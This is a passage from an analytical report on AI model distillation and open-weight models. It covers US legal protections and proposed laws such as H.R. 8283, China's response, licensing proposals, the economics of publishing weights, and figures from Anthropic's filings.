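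Chinese models' pattern of strengths is ambiguous evidence of distillation too. They come closest to American models on practical tests such as SWE-Bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs software, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern if practical skills are easier to copy, but CNAS points out that the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

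Distillation could be helping open-weight models even if they stay the same distance behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. We can't tell from this average how much distillation helped, because without it the gap might have been eight months or only four and a half.

To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of today's leading models, and outsiders have neither the companies' starting models nor their data. Keeping AI-written text out of the second model's training data would also be hard, because the public internet that every developer trains on now contains a great deal of it.

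Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April 2026 that models built on distillation would prove to have "fragile foundations" as American companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects Chinese laboratories to suffer only a temporary setback. He thinks it would be worst for independent laboratories, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. If American companies blocked distillation, the results could roughly test these views. Kratsios's view implies that both the independent laboratories and the large companies would fall behind and stay there, while Xu's implies that most would recover.

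## What the law protects in a model and its answers

American law protects a model's weights file fairly well as long as the file stays secret, but it protects much less against distillation. Most of the legal argument is about American law because the companies complaining about distillation are American.

### The weights file

Copyright covers computer programs, including compiled machine code, because a person wrote the source code it comes from. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that copyright covers model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have exercised creative control over a work, and it compares someone prompting an AI system to a customer instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think this comparison also fits an AI developer, who chooses the training data and methods but not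 the billions of numbers that result. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning questions into answers.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats copyright in model weights as an open question and considers whether the weights are a compressed copy of the training text. If they are, the copyright would belong to the people who wrote the text. A company could train a model on its own writing until the model memorised it, and then claim copyright in the weights as a copy of that writing. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company will try, because authors suing AI companies also argue that weights are a copy of the training text.

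Meta came close to testing the question in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unauthorised copies of its Llama model. Some recipients contested the notices, the copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up.

Patents offer little more protection. A company can patent a new method of training or running a model, but it has to publish the method, and someone who steals the finished model may be able to run it another way.

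Trade secret law fits better. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the default protection for algorithms and code, and lists three requirements. The information must not be generally known, it must be valuable for that reason, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The guarded weights of a hosted model should meet all three. Stealing them can be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, and breaking into a computer to get them violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking.

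A company that publishes its model's weights loses trade secret protection for them, and a company whose weights leak widely may lose it too. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on its licence, which may be only a contract with the people who accepted it.

### Why a distilled model is not a replanted seed

Vernon Bowman lost his case because every bean he grew was a new copy of a patented invention. Duplicating a weights file is similar, but the ruling would help the file's owner only if the file were patented.

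Distillation is further removed, because the student model contains none of its teacher's weights and often has a different architecture. The two models do share abilities. For example, DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it can all solve most of the problems in the MATH benchmark.

A patent can also cover a product that a competitor builds for itself. A company that took apart EMI's scanner and built its own could infringe a patent on how the scanner worked. A student model that used a patented method would infringe in the same way, but mathematical ability itself can't be patented. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that distillation doesn't in itself use a patented method, and that the AI companies have not claimed that it does. Justice Kagan wanted to prevent a 20-year patent from protecting only one sale. AI companies have a similar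 worry about their models' answers, but they have no patent on those answers for a court to enforce.

### The answers

AI companies probably don't own what their models write. The Copyright Office will not register text that a machine produced from a prompt alone, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that if anyone owns such text, it is the user. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the answers, and Anthropic's terms do the same for customers who keep to them. Both companies still restrict customers from using the answers to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley say it would be bizarre for a dictionary to restrict how readers use a word they learned there.

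Trade secret law is more contested. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary answers cannot be secret when anyone with an account can obtain them. The best precedent for the companies is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*. A business offered the public life insurance quotes from its private database, and a competitor automatically collected them in bulk. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the appeals court let the trade secret claim go ahead because the collector could have taken enough of the database to compete with its owner. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it involved a private database and allegations of copied software code.

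*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests instead that the abilities a distiller extracts may together meet the legal definition of a trade secret, though it concedes that this would be "a novel interpretation". This matters because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to sanction foreigners who commit serious trade secret theft. IAPS wanted the government to consider using the law against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

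Sokhansanj's reading of *Compulife* seems the better one for ordinary answers, because collecting enough insurance quotes reproduces the database itself, whereas collecting answers never reproduces the weights. The case is different for hidden reasoning traces, which companies do keep secret. Sokhansanj accepted that obtaining full hidden reasoning would change the case, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of it. In October Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting reasoning traces from Claude (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If distillers got past measures meant to hide those traces, Anthropic would have a much stronger trade secret claim than it has over ordinary answers.

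Distillation often breaks a company's terms of service, but suing for breach of contract may achieve little. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that AI companies had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce their terms. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, and courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far this applies to contracts, which come under state law. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that restrict competition to fare worse than terms against harmful uses. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

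Monsanto's one-season licence was backed by a patent, so when a court struck out the damages clause in Homan McFarling's case, the company could still recover $375,000. An AI company would have no patent to rely on if its terms proved unenforceable. An AI company's terms also do not bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a developer who trains on answers that a customer has posted online.

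The CFAA is the most promising law against the large campaigns, but it covers how distillers get access, not what they do with the answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database. The Supreme Court held that the law applies to people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, not to people who misuse information they are allowed to see. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the answers therefore probably doesn't violate the CFAA.

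A customer who returns under a false name after the company has cut off access may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Anthropic has described thousands of fake accounts, some replacing ones it had banned. That conduct is closer to *Cuomo* than to *Van Buren*.

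Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions. It also considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) a more direct fit for distillation than trade secret law, but notes that the United States would struggle to enforce indictments against people in China. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing laws are probably not enough against state-backed campaigns of this size.

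### The American response

On 23 April 2026 the White House sent the heads of government departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. In it Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. The Next Web reported that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable. The memorandum itself imposed no penalties. Sokhansanj notes that Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

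In a June memorandum on military AI, President Trump told officials to work with willing companies to protect models from theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities to build or improve another model, by any of three means:

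- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid training other models on the answers

The bill would have the government publish a list of foreign attackers and decide whether to put them on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the Entity List. The president could also freeze attackers' assets in the United States. Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the number and pattern of its queries and from their timing relative to another model's development.

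By including the third kind of attack, the bill would attach federal sanctions to terms that a court might refuse to enforce. The bill also counts a company as a model's owner if it holds only contractual rights over it, which avoids the question of whether anyone owns the weights or answers. The Center for Data Innovation generally supports the bill but objects that this definition relies too heavily on terms of service. Although the bill is aimed at China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign company that carries out such an attack, but not an American company that does the same.

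The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, but it then stalled. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Zhou had reported in October that the government had put no company on the list for distillation. It had listed Z.AI in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

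| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Shares intelligence on distillation with AI companies | White House policy since April |
| H.R. 8283 | Lists foreign distillers and allows sanctions | Approved by a House committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Has a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation | Proposed in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models | Proposed in October |
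| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and models derived from them | Proposed |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Requires licences, to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres | In force since 19 November |

The Senate provision could affect American companies, because its definition of a derived model includes models made by distillation. If officials read the definition broadly, the Defense Department might have to stop using Nvidia's Nemotron models, which learned largely from Chinese ones.

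Antitrust law makes competitors cautious about sharing customer information. Sokhansanj proposes official guidance or a narrow exemption so that AI companies can warn one another about fake accounts. IAPS reported in March that the leading companies were already sharing signs of distillation informally, and H.R. 8283 would add a confidential channel to the Commerce Department. Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt defences like its own, because distillers blocked by one service can move to another that is easier to use.

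So far the companies' own defences have probably done more than any law aimed at distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing a single anonymous source, that Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

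### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations in July 2026, after American officials reportedly considered sanctions. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) quotes the ministry calling the American approach "AI hegemony" and a double standard. The ministry said that many American companies distil Chinese models, and that some multinationals describe distillation as a widely used industry practice. Reuters reported that in talks that month, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique.

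The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its comparison leaves out permission. Chinese developers generally publish their open weights for others to use, so an American company can learn from them without opening a false account, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

### The argument over a new right

Those who want government action argue that distillation weakens the incentive to invest. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Just Security argues that the companies can recover this money from subscriptions and usage fees only if their models' abilities stay proprietary, and that Chinese laboratories undermine this by extracting those abilities and giving them away. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that China could stay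 six to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake it if the American AI industry faltered.

This is Arrow's problem of selling information. Most of these proposals would punish foreign companies for fraud or on national security grounds, rather than create the property right that Arrow's reasoning might suggest. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, came closer to proposing a general ban when he told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

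Opponents answer that the AI companies built their own models on other people's work. The companies trained on text from the public internet, generally without permission, and used open-source software and published research. They also learn from one another. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Sokhansanj argues that a legal right over a model's answers would let companies that learned from everyone stop others from learning from them, and would concentrate the industry further. Henderson and Lemley add that such restrictions discourage honest research, and would rather have lawmakers ban particular harmful uses of AI.

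Just Security replies that American courts can hold AI companies responsible for copyright infringement, whereas the Chinese campaigns relied on thousands of fake accounts and could benefit China's military. This is a good reason to act against the fake accounts, but it doesn't justify a general right over a model's answers, which would also bind an American start-up that paid for its account and used its own name.

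The evidence needed to settle the dispute is also missing. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether open-weight models already provide those abilities, before Congress considers anything stronger. That seems sensible, since estimates of distillation's contribution still range from a useful first step to the core of Chinese companies' strategy.

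### Licensing distillation

Another approach is to allow distillation, either freely or for a fee. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, the venture capital firm Sequoia and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, have made proposals of this kind. Y Combinator and Sequoia own shares in many young companies that would benefit from cheaper models, though Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. Thompson, who sells a subscription newsletter, has a less obvious stake.

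AI companies could sell distillation licences now, and H.R. 8283 would exempt any training that a model's owner authorises. A licence would let the seller charge distillers more than ordinary customers. Suppose a competitor could train a model alone for $300 million, or by distillation for $75 million in computing and $6 million in answers. It would pay up to $219 million for permission to distil, and the seller would gain from any fee larger than the profit it expected to lose to the new model.

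If the buyer then published its model's weights, other developers could distil that model without paying the original seller, just as free resale of saved seed limited the soybean breeder to one season's income. The seller would again have to rely on a contract, using the licence to forbid publication.

A law could instead let anyone distil for a set fee, much as Brazilian farmers pay a royalty when they deliver soybeans. Grain buyers there can test a delivery for Monsanto's gene, but no equally simple test shows which models a distilled model learned from. The clues that H.R. 8283 lists, such as the timing of queries, would help only if the seller could tell which queries came from the distiller.

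Open-weight models would also limit the fee. If the same competitor could train its model for $150 million by learning from an open-weight teacher, it would pay at most $69 million for permission to use the better teacher.

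## Open weights: giving the model away and earning elsewhere

A company that publishes its model's weights gives competitors the finished model for free, whereas a competitor that distils a hosted model has to pay for its answers. Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon have published the weights of models that were expensive to train. They hope to earn the money back elsewhere, as free software companies have done for decades.

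### Red Hat and free software

Linux is an operating system whose licence lets anyone copy, change and share the code. Red Hat, an American company, built a business on it by selling subscriptions that included tested releases, years of security fixes, technical support and an assurance that particular machines and programs would work together. In the year to February 2018 Red Hat's revenue was $2.9 billion, including $2.6 billion from subscriptions. IBM bought the company in 2019 for $34 billion.

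Competitors also copied the complement. In 2006 Oracle rebuilt Red Hat's version of Linux from the public code and sold support for it at less than half Red Hat's price, and Red Hat's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Volunteers offered another rebuild, CentOS, for free. In 2023 Red Hat restricted the full source code of its main product to customers and partners.

Red Hat's example is only partly encouraging for AI companies. Programmers at many companies wrote Linux, so Red Hat paid a small part of the first-copy cost, while a model's developer usually pays all of it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) also points out that outside programmers improve Linux itself, but people who adapt an open model contribute only indirectly, through training data, recipes and fault reports that the developer can use in its next model.

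### What a company gets for a free model

Cloud companies have the most obvious complement to sell, which is the computing power needed to run the model. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on Alibaba Cloud, and IBM does the same with its Granite models on its own cloud. Nvidia publishes models that run on the chips it sells. Mistral, a French developer, earns money by installing models for large companies.

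Hosting alone may not make up for the lost sales, since every other cloud company can host the same file. Suppose customers would spend $600 million a year on a model that only its developer hosts, and the developer keeps 60% of that after computing costs, or $360 million. If it publishes the weights, the price falls and use grows until customers spend $1 billion across all hosts. The developer's cloud receives a quarter of that spending and keeps 20% of its share, or $50 million. Publishing then pays only if customers who come for the model also buy enough storage, databases and other services to add $310 million in profit.

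If the model were weaker than others available and the developer could earn only $40 million by keeping it closed, publishing it would pay off immediately.

Publishing a model's weights can also lower a rival's prices. Once any host can offer a free model, customers will not pay much more for a closed one that does the same work. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Meta stands to gain from this because it earns its money from advertising and uses AI throughout its products. It wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

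The people who use and build on an open model are valuable to the company that makes it. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Someone who has spent months learning how Qwen behaves is more likely to choose the next Qwen and to buy hosting from its maker.

Governments have their own reasons to want open models. Francis (2026), in the magazine Palladium, suggests that China could use free models to "kneecap" the American AI industry by taking away the income that pays for training. But Francis presents this as what a single rational actor would do, and offers no evidence of a plan. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, an essay by an AI researcher, considers a Chinese industrial policy likely but doubts that outsiders can ever tell how far the laboratories depend on state money.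 The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for leading open models, so the policy motive isn't unique to China.

Recruiting is the least documented motive. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that programmers work on open-source software partly because it shows future employers what they can do. By the same logic, a researcher may prefer to work for a company whose work outsiders can download and examine. The two economic models below omit this motive.

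### How open should a developer be?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that must choose its price and its openness together. In their setup, the developer sells access to its AI model to an application maker, which pays a fee for each use and adapts the model into a product, such as a coding assistant. After one period, a rival developer arrives with an equally capable model at a low fee, and the application maker chooses again.

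The first developer can charge a high fee or a low one. It also picks a level of openness η, which covers published weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. Adapting its model to a quality of Q costs the application maker

cQ² / (1 + η)

where c sets the general level of costs. Users use the product more when it is better, so Q also measures use. Openness therefore increases the developer's income in the first period.

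In the second period openness works both for and against the developer. Experience with its model makes further adaptation cheaper, dividing the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of this learning. But the application maker can reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model, which divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. Both developers are fully open in the second period, because there is no later period in which openness could hurt them. If both also charge the low fee, the application maker stays when

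kQ ≥ η

A developer can satisfy this condition by being less open, or by charging less so that the application maker uses the model more and learns more. The table applies the formulas to one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, in which each use earns the application maker 5, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and η is at most 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Most profitable strategy | Fee in first period | Openness in first period | Application maker stays? | Developer's total profit |
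|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | No | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | Yes | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs more than it is worth, so the developer opens the model fully, charges the high fee and accepts losing the customer. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but opens little of the model, to make switching harder. When learning is strong, the developer cuts the fee, and the customer uses the model so much that the experience gained outweighs the help that openness gives the rival.

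A law requiring full openness can backfire in this model. At k = 0.26 the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5 to earn what it could in the first period. The application maker's use would fall by 42% in that period and rise by 4% in the next. The sum of the benefit to users and the profits of all three companies would fall by about 13.0 in the first period and rise by 8.4 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the application maker's experience carries over to the rival's model. They also find that a subsidy for using AI models can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and to become less open.

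The economic model is most useful for showing why price and openness have to be judged together. It fits fully open weights less well, because it assumes the developer alone sets the price of its hosted service. Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut a fee of 2.5. The economic model also assumes the rival's AI model is exactly as capable as the first, which leaves out competition between developers to build better ones.

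### What openness seems to earn

Jamison and Yu, at the University of Florida, tried to measure the motives using monthly figures from July 2023 to October 2025 for 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks, for its weights, licence, data and architecture, and for how freely others could adapt it and run it. Every model's weights were public, so the differences came from the other five marks. They measured adoption by the number of models that developers built on each one, and quality by a benchmark index, also from 0 to 1.

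Their first equation explains adoption. The effect of openness on it (in the units of a standard model of choice) is

6.45 − 14.92q

where q is the model's quality. The effect is about 3.9 for a model of median quality, 0.17, and falls to zero at a quality of 0.43. Above that level, more openness goes with less adoption. They suggest that people cannot run the best models on their own machines and so gain less from having the file, although their data do not test this explanation.

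The second equation relates the quality of a company's next model to that model's size, the quality of the current model and the number of developers who built on the current model. A hundred more developers were associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality. That is large relative to a median of 0.17, but the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of models and is marginally significant.

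In their third step, Jamison and Yu assume that each company had already chosen the openness that suited it best, so the cost of being slightly more open equals the immediate return plus the value of a better model later. They worked out this cost from the companies' choices, then estimated how much of it each return could explain. Immediate returns, such as sales of complementary services, covered less than half. Of the four companies they compared, only Qwen had a clearly positive immediate return. It is also the only one that belongs to a large cloud provider.

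They conclude that companies publish models mainly as an investment in future ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from their calculations. To calculate the costs, they had to assume an immediate return per adopter of 2.5, but the second stage then estimated it at 0.03. When they tried to repeat the calculation until the two values agreed, it became numerically unstable. Their equation also leaves out other motives, such as hurting a rival, so the estimate of future value could include some of these. The finding that companies are less open as their models approach the frontier depends less on these steps, because it appears in the openness scores themselves.

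### Many users, little money

In a 2025 study by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, open models processed about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Closed models, chiefly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, processed the rest. MIT Sloan reports that open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and soon narrowed the gap, and that they cost 87% less to run. At that price, a fifth of the tokens brings in only about 3% of the revenue.

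Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better. Nagle (2025) summarises the estimate in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, published by the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Staying with closed models may be more reasonable than the estimate suggests, since benchmark scores and prices leave out the cost of testing a new model, retraining staff and satisfying a security department.

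Use of open models has since grown sharply. A July 2026 count in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a venture capitalist's blog post, puts them at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to an open or closed model. If open models were still 87% cheaper, they would earn less than a quarter of the revenue from those tokens. Their token share is probably lower outside OpenRouter, whose customers are developers who can change models in a few minutes. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the count excludes those purchases.

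Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in automating repetitive work, such as the routine office tasks that companies handle with software. These companies buy in bulk and can check whether a cheap model is good enough.

### The price a closed model can charge

Suppose a company can give a task to an open model for $1 or a closed one for $2. The open model fails on 10% of attempts and the closed one on 6%, and an employee has to repair each failure. If a repair costs $50, the open model costs $6 a task including repairs and the closed one costs $5, so the closed model is worth buying at any price up to $3. If a repair costs $5, the closed model is worth at most $1.20 a task.

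The limit is

highest price = open model's price + (difference in failure rate × cost of a failure)

As open models improve, the gap in failure rates between open and closed models shrinks, and the limit on a closed model's price falls towards the price of running the open one. Competing hosts keep that price near the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model can then keep prices up only by moving on to work that open models still do badly. According to Interconnects, the cost of a task has dropped steeply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models have made more valuable tasks possible.

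Recent prices fit this loosely. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 58. Customers who pay twice as much for three more points presumably find failures expensive, or have reasons that the index does not capture. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, so open models had not yet held down its overall sales.

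Interconnects predicts that open models will earn more in total than closed models, but that hosts, application makers and others will divide the money, while a few closed developers keep high margins. This resembles Teece's account of imitation, in which the owners of complementary assets profit from an invention when the inventor cannot.

### About three months behind

The price limit depends on how quickly open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as an open model and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index designed to be comparable over time.

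| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These lags grow every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, scoring 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have had private models at these levels earlier.

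Epoch AI has estimated in one case that open models lag closed ones by three months on average, and its average for 2026 is four months, roughly the gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The choice of test changes the estimate by more than that one-month difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

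Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same contrast. Artificial Analysis placed it behind only Opus 5.5 at its launch, but it came 13th in Agent Arena, a ranking based on how well models served real users in more than 17,500 long sessions. Wen Zhou, who reported the ranking for the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), explains that few people can run the model themselves because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression. Most users of such a model will still pay somebody to host it.

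### One to sell and one to give away

On 12 October 2026 Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it considers as good as other companies' best models, and kept its weights private. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it says is less capable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and capability. Wang also thinks that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

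Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model's 816 billion weights fit on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and lists seven outside services that run it for customers. Here Apple and the hosts sell the complements. Patience notes that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force, and thinks the free model will be good enough for many companies that might have paid for Muse Wonder.

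A company that published its best model would have little reason to sell a weaker one. If Meta publishes its second-best model, it loses some sales of its best, but OpenAI and Anthropic lose some sales too, and they have more to lose.

In November 2026, Alibaba also withheld the weights of a new model, Qwen4-Max, which it said rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba already had a large cloud business and thousands of developers using its open models. Because no other host can offer Qwen4-Max, the model brings customers to Alibaba Cloud. The decision also counts against the idea that Chinese companies generally publish their best models because the state wants them to.

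Moonshot, which has no comparable cloud business, published its best model. It began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, as it had promised, so it had only a 12-day lead over other hosts. It still sells a version that answers two to three times faster at twice the price. Moonshot is also short of computing power and could not have served every customer anyway, and companies that would not send their data to a Chinese start-up can run the model on their own machines. These considerations probably explain its choice better than any general rule about how close a model is to the frontier.

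### Licences that keep something back

A developer can publish weights and still reserve some of the income through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, and they include Meta's main competitors. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, required no payment, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name prominently. Mistral was stricter with its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 and withheld the free licence from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

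These thresholds let a developer charge different customers different prices, as journal publishers did with libraries and scholars. Small users pay nothing and help the model spread, and the developer can negotiate with the few who would pay most. Muse Spark Open follows this approach, with what Meta describes as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free.

Other hosts are harder to charge because they compete with the developer's own service. Software companies faced this problem first. MongoDB, which makes a free database program, changed its licence in 2018 so that anyone selling the program as a hosted service had to publish the code for the whole service. Amazon responded in January 2019 with its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB. Meta instead took a percentage of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama, according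 to a filing in a copyright lawsuit made public in March 2025.

Red Hat's customers had reason to stay on good terms with the company because they kept needing security fixes. A host with a model file needs nothing more from the developer until the next model comes out, so the developer has only its licence to rely on. Large American and European companies will usually respect the terms because they are easy to identify and have money to lose. A small host abroad can ignore the terms at little risk, which is one reason to set the threshold at hundreds of millions of users.

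## Whether copying reduces investment in frontier models

A developer trains a frontier model if it expects to earn back the cost before a better model replaces it. Copying shortens the period in which the developer can charge well above the cost of serving customers, so developers may never train some models that would otherwise have paid for themselves, though nobody knows how many. The best public accounts come from Anthropic, the company that complains most about copying.

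### When training pays

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, a theoretical paper on service firms that replace staff with AI, write the condition for training a model as

(p − c) × U ≥ F

where p is the price of one unit of use, c is the cost of the computing that serves it, U is all the use the developer expects over the model's selling life (counting later use for less), and F is the first-copy cost. The margin on all that use has to repay the training.

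Banerjee and Wang keep the price constant over the model's life. Copies push it down, so the condition needs one margin for the lead time and another for afterwards:

m₁L + m₂(T − L) ≥ F

L is the lead time in months, T is the selling life, m₁ is the monthly margin during the lead, and m₂ is the monthly margin after copies arrive.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and sells for 12 months. It earns $1 billion a month above serving costs while it is ahead, and $0.2 billion a month after that.

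| Lead time | Margin earned over 12 months | Surplus after training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $9.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 7 months | $8.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 5 months | $6.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 3 months | $4.8 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Each month of lead is worth $0.8 billion to the developer, which breaks even at four and a half months. If copiers cut the lead from nine months to five, the developer loses nearly all its profit but still trains the model. Customers gain from the lower prices, and society as a whole loses nothing.

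A more expensive model that cost $8 billion and sold equally well would earn a profit of $1.6 billion with a nine-month lead but lose $1.6 billion with a five-month lead, so nobody would train it if they expected the shorter lead. In this example, copying stops every project that costs between $6.4 billion and $9.6 billion, but cheaper projects would still be profitable.

### Anthropic's accounts

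Anthropic had to publish its finances in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

The table's figures come from the October filing, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI* and Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Some of the 2025 amounts are calculated from the ratios and growth rates in those sources.

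| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on computing | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.78 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |

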